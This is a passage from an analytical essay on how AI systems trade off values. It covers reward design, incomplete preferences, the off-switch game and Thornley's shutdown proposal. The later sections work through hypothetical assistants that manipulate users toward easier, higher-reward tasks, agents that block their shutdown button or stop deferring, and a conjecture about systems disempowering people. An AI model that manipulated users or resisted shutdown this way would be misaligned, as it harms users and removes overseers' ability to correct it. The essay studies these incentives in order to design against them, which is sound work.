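Other studies found more specific leanings. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for ranked lists of five recommendations in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. AI-related options appeared in 61% of the career lists and nearly all the lists of subjects to study, and usually ranked first when they appeared. The researchers acknowledge that there is no authoritative standard for how often AI should appear, so the lists alone do not prove bias, but they do show how often people with open questions would get the same answer.

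Models sometimes weigh the same benefits differently depending on who seems to be asking. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent four models 80,000 queries about job negotiations, using names and pronouns to signal whether equally qualified candidates were men or women. Every model suggested higher salary targets for men, by $1,594 to $15,915. The models also gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher priority for men. The queries included no information about the candidates' families or priorities, so the models relied on a stereotype to decide how much each benefit mattered relative to the others.

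A model can also skew a comparison when one of the options involves its own developer. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a user torn between staying in an interesting job and taking an offer with better pay and a team to lead. The user asks only for relevant research papers and short summaries. The model's choice of papers and its interpretation of the same paper depended on whether its developer was the current employer or the company making the offer.

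Uniform decisions are not always harmful. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if employers all switched from their own hiring algorithms to a shared one, the same number of people would end up without a job, provided the number of jobs stayed the same. They give more weight to the objection that employers who share an algorithm lose the benefit of independent judgements and try fewer unfamiliar candidates.

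This defence does not apply well to advice. A fixed number of jobs limits how much a hiring algorithm can change the total, but nothing similar stops an adviser from steering all 10,000 people toward the same kind of life. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a shared algorithm can include randomness. An adviser that picked between the two jobs at random would not steer the group, but few people want career advice chosen that way.

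### Five decisions compared

The table applies the conditions to typical cases of five decisions.

| Condition | Planning a journey | Summarising a document | Career advice | Emigration | Emergency triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose is fixed | Yes | Yes, once the reader states it | No | No | Yes |
| Those affected accept a range of rates | Usually | Usually | Often not | Often not | Not individually |
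| One option wins, or any undominated one will do | Usually | Usually | No | No | Not in close cases |
| Rights and minimums are absent or set as limits | Yes, if the planner filters for access | Yes, if accuracy is a limit | Partly | No | Only if the rules set them |
| Options stay within the tested range | Yes, for ordinary services | Usually | No | No | Usually |
| Repeated tie-breaks do not steer people | Usually | Usually, except for news | No | No | Only if someone checks |
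| Is one number acceptable? | Yes | Yes, within limits | No | No | Only as an official rule |

Most readers will accept any reasonable balance between length and coverage in a summary once they have said what they need it for. They would not accept a wrong dose in a prescription summary to get a shorter one, so accuracy should be a fixed requirement. Summaries of political news are riskier, because leaving out the same kind of story for millions of readers could change what they think is happening.

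The decision to emigrate meets almost none of these conditions. Someone deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich dictatorship is also choosing what sort of life to lead, and her children may bear much of the burden. She can still let a system handle narrow parts of the decision, such as finding the cheapest way to ship her furniture, just as a person choosing a career can let one compare commuting times. The danger is that the system will add up these partial scores and present the total as a verdict on the whole decision.

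Triage is the hardest case to classify. The purpose is fixed and staff have to treat someone first, but patients have not agreed to the rates and cannot easily go elsewhere. Medical staff may not agree on the rates either. Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus more on diagnosis and treatment. Both groups accept the same broad ethical principles, but pooling their judgements could hide how differently they apply them. A hospital could still justify a triage score the way the transplant network justifies its score for donor lungs, by publishing the rates, checking the results and letting people challenge them. The justification would come from that procedure, because individual patients may well reject the rates.

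### A reason to seek easy contexts

If one number suits a single narrow context, a designer might try to build a general assistant by giving it a different score for each context. The reward becomes R(s, c), where s is the current situation and c is the context, such as the user's latest instruction. Within each context the assistant follows the rates that people accept there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that this plan has a flaw if the assistant cares about its total reward:

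U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

Adding up rewards across contexts puts every context on one scale, which gives the assistant a reason to prefer some contexts to others. Suppose it earns 0.5 a turn for checking proofs, which is hard, and 0.9 a turn for tidying bibliographies, which is easy. If at least three turns remain, it can earn more in total by spending one of them, for no reward, persuading the user to ask for bibliographies.

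| Turns remaining | Total from checking proofs | Total from persuading, then tidying |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.1 |

The assistant does best to check the proofs when only two turns are left, but to talk the user out of them when three or more remain. Its incentive therefore depends on how far ahead its rewards extend.

It also depends on numbers that nobody chose for this purpose. Adding 0.5 to every reward for checking proofs would not change which way of checking a proof scores best. But each turn spent checking proofs would then earn 1.0, and the assistant would do better to steer users toward proofs. Comparing one proof check with another gives no information about how proofs compare with bibliographies, so the difference in reward between the two contexts results from where each scale happens to start. A designer could try to balance the rewards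 across contexts, but would have to keep adjusting them as the assistant improved more at some tasks than at others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant incomplete preferences. It would rank the ways of carrying out ten turns of proof checking against each other, and do the same for one turn of persuasion followed by nine of bibliographies, but it would have no preference between the two schedules. It could then do its best at whatever the user asked without a reason to change the request. The researchers adapted the idea from Thornley's proposal for AI systems that do not resist being shut down. The idea carries over because shutdown amounts to a switch to a context that never gives any reward.

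Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents based on Thornley's proposal, and Thorstad (2026) assesses the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button that made the run last longer. They learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of run while choosing almost at random between the lengths.

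Thorstad objects that this neutrality wastes opportunities. In one grid, an agent that presses the button gets five steps instead of two and can collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same even if the longer run offered a thousand coins. A tutor neutral between contexts would have the same fault, because it would suggest an easier exercise to a struggling student no more often than chance. The designer could recover some of the benefit by letting the student ask what to try next, so that a good suggestion counts as part of the current task. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to build such gaps into AI systems at scale, or whether the training method works for switching between contexts.

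The sum also shows only what a system would have reason to do if it maximised that sum. Thorstad argues that predictions of resistance to shutdown need further assumptions about a system's other goals. The same is true here, because an assistant that gave enough weight to its user's wishes would not interfere with the choice of task.

Evidence from current models is indirect. Models favour some tasks when they can choose. *Social Priors* (2026) has models choose between two tasks and carry out the one they pick, and it describes tedium as the largest known preference in such research. But choosing a task is very different from manipulating a user. A closer test could borrow from the design of *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent's surroundings, not its instructions, tempt it to take a shortcut. Two versions allow the shortcut, but it helps with the task in only one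 of them. Comparing the two shows whether usefulness itself affects what agents do. Designers have reason to run such tests for context-seeking, but not to assume that every assistant with a summed reward will do it.

### Tools and long-running agents

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most existing AI systems were best thought of as tools. A route planner, for example, does a limited amount of computing and stops. It has no representation of itself or its surroundings, so it cannot prefer a longer run or a different user. Their defence of narrow scores depends on systems being this limited, and they expected problems with general assistants that kept running across contexts.

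Such assistants now exist. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that plan, keep a lasting memory, use software tools and act with limited human intervention. For these agents, the claim that AI systems are tools by default is out of date. A single score still suits a bounded system, but designers now have to build the bounds themselves. They can end each task at a fixed time, give no reward for anything that happens in later tasks, and withhold permissions that the task does not need. The assistant in the example above would gain nothing from persuasion if its rewards stopped after two turns.

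Permissions matter because an agent with a narrow purpose can still affect things outside it. Suppose an agent that books travel can also edit the traveller's calendar. If it moves a meeting to get her a cheaper journey, it trades her colleagues' time for a lower fare, using an exchange rate that none of them gave it.

Agents can also stray from their task when they have nothing to gain. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent holding a book beside a shelf, where the obvious next step is to shelve the book even if the user wanted it on the desk. In a simulated environment, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when its surroundings suggested a concrete next step, compared with 28.9% when they left a choice open. Removing the reward for wandering would not fix this, so the designer also has to check that the agent follows its instructions.

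Some agents now choose their goals as well as their actions. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared five models with people who could decide what to learn. The people explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either exploited a single solution or performed poorly, and separate runs of the same model varied little. An agent that chooses its own goals may therefore fail two conditions, because its purpose is not fixed in advance and many users may end up with the same one.

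### Whether every choice reveals a rate

An economist might reply that a designer who refuses to set a rate between two values only hides it, because choices imply a rate anyway. A traveller who pays $10 more to save 15 minutes seems to value her time at $40 an hour or more, whether or not she would say so.

But a single choice reveals at most one end of a range. If the traveller takes A on Monday and B on Tuesday at the same fares, she may have an exact rate of $40 and be indifferent between the journeys. Her choices fit equally well with a range of $30 to $50 and a gap in her preferences, where she neither ranks the journeys nor considers them equal. Only a further test, such as a small discount on one fare, would distinguish these explanations.

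The reply is more convincing about AI systems that make choices for people. Chen and colleagues' three models consistently favoured growth over connection, although nobody had given them an explicit rate for trading one against the other. Removing the score from a system does not remove the rates at which it trades values against each other, so the designer still has to test which values it favours.

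However, a rate is not acceptable just because it exists. A musician who chooses the law is making a decision about her own life, but a system that chooses it for her applies a rate she has not accepted, when it could have shown her both careers instead. A public body with a fixed budget, by contrast, has to fund some treatments and not others. The reply is therefore a good argument for publishing official rates but a poor one for scoring careers.

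### Whether any context stays narrow

The opposite worry is that the conditions are never safely met, because small decisions have wide effects. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which Zhi-Xuan later co-wrote (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), supports this worry. It traces what happens to a person's wish for meaningful connection online. A recommender system turns the wish into measures of engagement, the company turns those into daily active users, and markets turn them into quarterly revenue. A system that maximises engagement every night can trap people in compulsive scrolling, even though ranking one night's videos looks like a narrow task.

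Commercial choices can also have wider effects. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market in which language models choose for shippers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to those choices. The models agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, and whether that agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions. A designer who considered each shipper's narrow choice separately would miss the effect on the market.

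These examples show that a designer needs to keep checking a context after approving it, though they don't show that every context widens. When a grocery app replaces an out-of-stock olive oil, for example, the choice affects a few meals and a pound or two, and the shopper can return the bottle. The conditions already rule out the recommender system, because people never accepted engagement as a measure of connection and the system changes their habits as it runs.

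A designer can also plan for a context that stops being narrow. The planner can stop and ask the traveller when an option falls outside the range she considered, and the company can look at patterns across all its customers as well as at single bookings. The traveller also needs a way to tell the planner when a trip is more than a commute, for example because her father is in a hospital on the slower route.

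## Methods that keep several values apart

A journey planner that adds fares and minutes into one total gives the traveller no way to see whether fare or time determined her route. Engineers can instead record each value separately and combine them late or not at all. There are four main ways to do this.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector rewards | A separate reward for each value | Learn a total for each value and drop dominated policies | A list of undominated policies | More computation, and someone must choose from the list |
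| Strict priorities | The values in order of importance | Compare on the first value, and use the next only to break ties | Usually one policy | Lower values may never count |
| Limits | One value to maximise and a limit on each of the others | Drop policies that break a limit, then maximise | The best permitted policy | Someone must set the limits |
| Set of utility functions | A range of acceptable scores | Score every option with every function | An action if all agree, otherwise a question | More computation and interruptions |

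### Learning without a fixed exchange rate

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent receives a list of rewards, called a vector, at each step. For journey A, the traveller's planner would record −20 for the fare and −1 for each minute, and keep the totals separate as (−20, −30). The totals are (−10, −45) for journey B and (−30, −60) for journey C. The planner drops C, which is worse than A and B on both fare and time, and keeps the other two.

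In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) stress that such an agent can adapt quickly when priorities change. If the traveller's time becomes worth $50 an hour instead of $30, the planner can switch from B to A using totals it already has. An agent that learned only from full costs at $30 an hour would have to learn again. Separate totals also allow better explanations, because the planner can report that B saves $10 and takes 15 minutes longer, not merely that B scored higher.

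Methods that keep several values apart are less mature than scalar methods and need more computation, and the extra computation grows with the number of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley estimate that under 1% of reinforcement learning research deals with multiple objectives.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Kangyu Wang, 2025) describes a medical use of undominated lists. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donor livers in the United States. They recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances separately, then identified the undominated rules. They left the choice among these rules to policymakers, who can see how a trade-off would affect patients before adopting it. Each rule still ranks patients automatically, and some use a single number to do it.

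### The dispute over whether one reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. A squirrel that minimises hunger in a complicated world has to perceive, remember and plan. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, discovered new opening sequences. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may have several objectives, but say that one reward can "represent weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, had gone further in 2015, when he responded to a talk of theirs by saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

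Vamplew and colleagues concede that one reward may be enough for acquiring knowledge and for imitation, but they object that weighted sums miss some good compromises, such as the balanced job in the earlier example. They also argue from biology, where pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait, and the value the brain gives to food or water depends on whether the animal is hungry or thirsty.

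The biological argument can support either side. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution optimises for reproductive fitness alone and produced animals with many drives. Silver and colleagues could cite this as a case of one objective producing an agent with several. A practical reply is that engineers who can specify several rewards directly need not wait for an agent to develop them.

Bowling and colleagues' axioms and the tasks for which Abel, Dabney and colleagues found no Markov reward later showed that Sutton's remark was too strong. But some of the objections to a single score apply only to weighted sums. Adding the square roots of the values gives a score that selects the balanced job, and when fares come in whole cents, a large enough penalty can reproduce a strict priority.

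Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley answer that scores of this kind have their own drawbacks. An agent cannot apply the formula until it knows the final total for each value, so it gets no reward until the task ends, which makes learning slow. The result also depends on whether the agent averages before or after applying the formula. Under the square-root formula, a coin toss between the two extreme jobs scores lower than the balanced job if the agent averages the final scores (3.16 against 4), but higher if it averages the ratings first (4.47 against 4). The first calculation suits someone who will keep one job for life, and the second suits someone who can alternate between them. An agent that receives only the finished score can learn only the first calculation.

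The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Even if one reward is enough to make a system capable, it could still poorly describe what people want from that system, so the claim about ability is no reason to put people's values on one scale. Silver and colleagues, who make that claim, imagine an agent that earns a point for each round pebble and ends up founding a corporation to collect them. Vamplew and colleagues liken this to the thought experiment in which an AI system that maximises paperclips consumes every available resource.

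### Strict priorities and limits

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon propose a strict priority for obeying a shutdown instruction. They give each plan one score for obedience and another for work, and compare the work scores only when obedience is equal. Adding a bonus for obedience to a single score would not guarantee this priority. If a system earned 25 points for obeying but could earn 10 points for each task it finished by disobeying, it would score higher by disobeying whenever three or more tasks remained. A larger bonus would only raise that number of tasks, and an infinite bonus would give every obedient plan the same infinite score, whether the work was good or bad.

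Ranking values in strict order suits shutdown because a system either obeys or does not, so options often tie on obedience and lower-ranked values can decide between them. It suits safety much less well because every drive carries some risk of killing someone. A self-driving car designed to put "do not kill" strictly first might never make a trip, even a short one for coffee. Engineers could fix this by treating tiny risks as zero, but they would then be deciding how much risk of death is acceptable for the sake of a trip.

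Limits also seem to avoid an exchange rate. The designer of the self-driving taxi set one on the average safety margin, and the taxi does best by mixing policy Q (punctuality 3, margin −1) with policy R (punctuality 0, margin 1):

| Required safety margin | Share of trips using Q | Average punctuality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.5 |
| −0.2 | 60% | 1.8 |

Relaxing the limit by 0.2 gains 0.3 of punctuality, so near this limit, each unit of safety margin requires giving up 1.5 units of punctuality. Economists call this exchange rate the shadow price of the limit. The designer accepts it even if she never calculates it.

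But she could not replace the limit with a weight equal to its shadow price. If the taxi maximised punctuality plus 1.5 times the safety margin, Q and R would tie at 1.5, so it might follow Q on every trip and break the limit. A limit fixes the level of safety, and its shadow price depends on the available policies. With a fixed weight, the level of safety depends on those policies instead. A designer who wants to guarantee a minimum should therefore set a limit, then check the shadow price to see whether the limit is reasonable.

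### Acting only when every score agrees

A list of undominated options does not show which choices are hard. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be undominated, since each offers something the other lacks, yet nobody would hesitate between them. A system's uncertainty does not show which choices are hard either, because a 50/50 split in its probabilities could come from ignorance or indifference.

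Wang suggests giving a system several reward models with slightly different weights. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members each hold one permitted ranking. The system acts when the models are unanimous and treats disagreement as a sign of a gap. Here are invented ratings for the three replies to the lawyer who wants to become a clarinettist:

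| Reply | Warmth, candour | Score with weight 0.4 on warmth | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (encouraging) | 8, 2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| A+ (tidied up) | 8.5, 2.5 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| B (blunt) | 2, 8 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The models all rank A+ above A but differ on how A+ compares with B, as people did. The chatbot could then ask the user whether he wants encouragement or a frank assessment.

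Wang offers this as a concept and has not tested it. Using several models would be slower and more expensive than using one. Models that learn from the same data may also share its errors, so even full agreement among them would not show that they are right. Developers would also need a source for the range of weights, perhaps people who can label two replies "incomparable".

### Whether the trade-off disappears

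The list of undominated options can be long. Suppose 1,000 options vary at random on two unrelated criteria. Sort them from best to worst on the first criterion. An option is undominated only if it beats every option above it on the second, and the chance of that is 1 for the first option, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. These chances add up to about 7, which is the average number of undominated options. With three criteria the average is about 29, and with four it is about 76. Someone can compare seven options, but with 76 she will probably sort them by a score or ask for a recommendation, and both methods reintroduce a weighting of the criteria.

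Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that their agents also turn the separate values into one number, using a utility function that someone supplies. But this happens inside the agent, after it has learned about each value. Postponing the trade-off in this way is still useful, because people can see what they would give up with each option, and two people can choose differently from the same list.

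A set of utility functions is easier for people to specify than a single one, because they can give a range of exchange rates instead of an exact rate. A traveller who cannot say whether an hour is worth $38 or $42 can still rule out $5 and $500. But the ends of the range can change what the planner does. It books journey B without asking if the range is $30 to $39, but asks the traveller if the range is $30 to $41. A system avoids making the trade-off only when it declines to choose, and then someone else usually has to make it.

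### Uncertain objectives

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should not rank every outcome. His case rests on theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. A simplified version uses three principles:

1. Adding people with lives worth living, while making everyone else happier, does not make the world worse.
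2. An equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average happiness.
3. A small, very happy population is better than a vast one whose lives are barely worth living.

The argument starts with a small, very happy population. Under the first principle, adding a vast number of barely happy people while making the original people slightly happier does not make things worse. Under the second, making everyone equally happy at a slightly higher average is an improvement. Under the third, the resulting population is worse than the original one. These rankings form a circle, so no complete ranking satisfies all three principles.

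Eckersley would leave some comparisons unsettled instead of abandoning a principle. He proves that at least two principles must then be uncertain, because if only one were, transitivity would settle its comparison against it. A system could instead assign probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking breaks at least one of the three principles, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be a third or more. For k principles that form a cycle, that minimum is 1/k.

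This also applies to objectives that a system learns from people, since their judgements reflect the same conflicting principles. But the theorems do not show that uncertainty is better than giving up a principle, which many philosophers do. Eckersley prefers uncertainty because he thinks people disagree too much for a designer to choose responsibly which principle to give up. A system that is uncertain which option is better might do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, search for a clearly better option or treat the options as equal. He concedes that none of these is ideal.

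He also conjectures that powerful systems certain of their open-ended objectives would almost always try to disempower others, while systems uncertain of their objectives would do so only to those who threatened a wide range of objectives. The claim about uncertain systems is doubtful, because money and computing power help with almost any objective. A system whose possible objectives conflicted on everything else might still favour acquiring them at other people's expense.

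### Handing hard choices back to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise when options are on a par and bring in a person. She thinks a machine may flip a coin when its options are uncertain, incomparable or vaguely ranked, but not when they are on a par. People can settle such a choice by committing to one option. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* explains why she would not let a machine guess the answer: it might predict which option a person would commit to, but its values will differ from the person's unless the person actually commits. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) quotes her as calling this design "a necessary fix for alignment to be achieved", although an expensive one.

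Goodman (2021) concludes in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve. He argues that some rival definitions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one before engineers can build it into an algorithm.

Wang is less strict. Picking arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona seems fine even if neither is better, and a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would be dangerous. Vamplew and colleagues describe a parrot loose in an automated factory whose system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If no supervisor answers, the system can try to shut down safely. But if the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for review.

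Chang's rule also requires a machine to distinguish parity from vagueness and incomparability, and philosophers still disagree about that distinction even in the simplest examples. The stakes are a more practical guide to when the machine should ask. A wrong guess between journeys A and B costs the traveller at most $2.50, and a two-minute question would take $1 to $1.67 worth of her time. Asking the young musician about her career would take no longer, but she could lose years to a wrong guess.

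### Why forced choices weaken the reason to ask

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model called the off-switch game to study when an assistant should defer to a person. The assistant can carry out a plan, drop it, or let the person approve or veto it. Suppose it gives the plan a 70% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Carrying it out is worth 4 on average. If she never misjudges a plan, deferring is worth 7, because she will veto a bad one. If she misjudges plans with probability e, deferring is worth 7 − 10e.

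| How often she misjudges | Value of carrying out the plan | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 7 |
| 20% of the time | 4 | 5 |
| 40% of the time | 4 | 3 |

Benavoli and colleagues show that forced choices can make a rational person look as if she makes mistakes:

1. She has two values and cannot rank some pairs of options.
2. When she has to choose anyway, she settles on a weight, which varies a little from one occasion to the next.
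3. She therefore sometimes reverses her choice between the same two options.
4. An assistant that assumes she has a single utility function treats the reversals as errors, and so expects less from her veto.

If the assistant is also certain what she wants, deferring is never its best action. Forced choices therefore weaken the case for deferring, but deferring can still be best when the assistant is uncertain, depending on numbers like those in the table.

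Benavoli and colleagues propose letting a person report that she cannot rank two options, and giving the assistant a separate payoff for each value. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated. This is weaker than the result for complete preferences, where deferring to a rational person is always optimal for an uncertain assistant, although they call the two results essentially equivalent. When preferences are incomplete, acting without asking may also be undominated, which would leave the assistant with no decisive reason to defer.

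Penalising questions further weakens the assistant's reason to defer. In the first row of the table, deferring is worth 3 more than acting, so the assistant would stop asking if the penalty for each question were more than 3. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalise questions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that an assistant may avoid shutdown even when the person is rational and both want the same outcome, if each has information the other lacks. Allowing people to report gaps in their preferences would not solve this.

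### Deliberate gaps and shutdown

Thornley's shutdown proposal puts gaps in the agent's own preferences. Thorstad sets out the assumptions behind the shutdown problem, including that the agent's preferences are transitive, that they do not depend on which other options are available, and that the agent uses them to plan by reasoning backwards from its last choice. Such an agent acts on its preferences between the lotteries its actions produce. If it expects to achieve more by staying on, it will tend to prevent shutdown.

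Thornley would give the agent preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. The agent would then have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, even if the longer run came with one extra coin. If it were instead indifferent between the two, the extra coin would give it a reason to keep running.

But an agent with a gap in its preferences may still block the shutdown button, since it has no preference against a longer run. Thornley therefore adds a rule for gambles: the agent rejects an action if another does at least as well for every possible run length and better for some. If blocking the button makes a long run more likely but uses up a coin, the agent rejects blocking, because it would have one coin fewer at every run length.

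| Action | Coins if the run is short | Coins if the run is long |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 6 |
| Block the button | 2 | 5 |

The agent leaves the button alone because blocking it costs a coin however long the run lasts, and the higher chance of a long run does not count in favour of blocking. If blocking were free, the rule would not forbid it.

The designer leaves this gap in the agent's preferences so that the agent has no reason to resist shutdown. The gap does not represent anyone's indecision, since the agent's owner may well prefer six coins from a long run to three from a short one.
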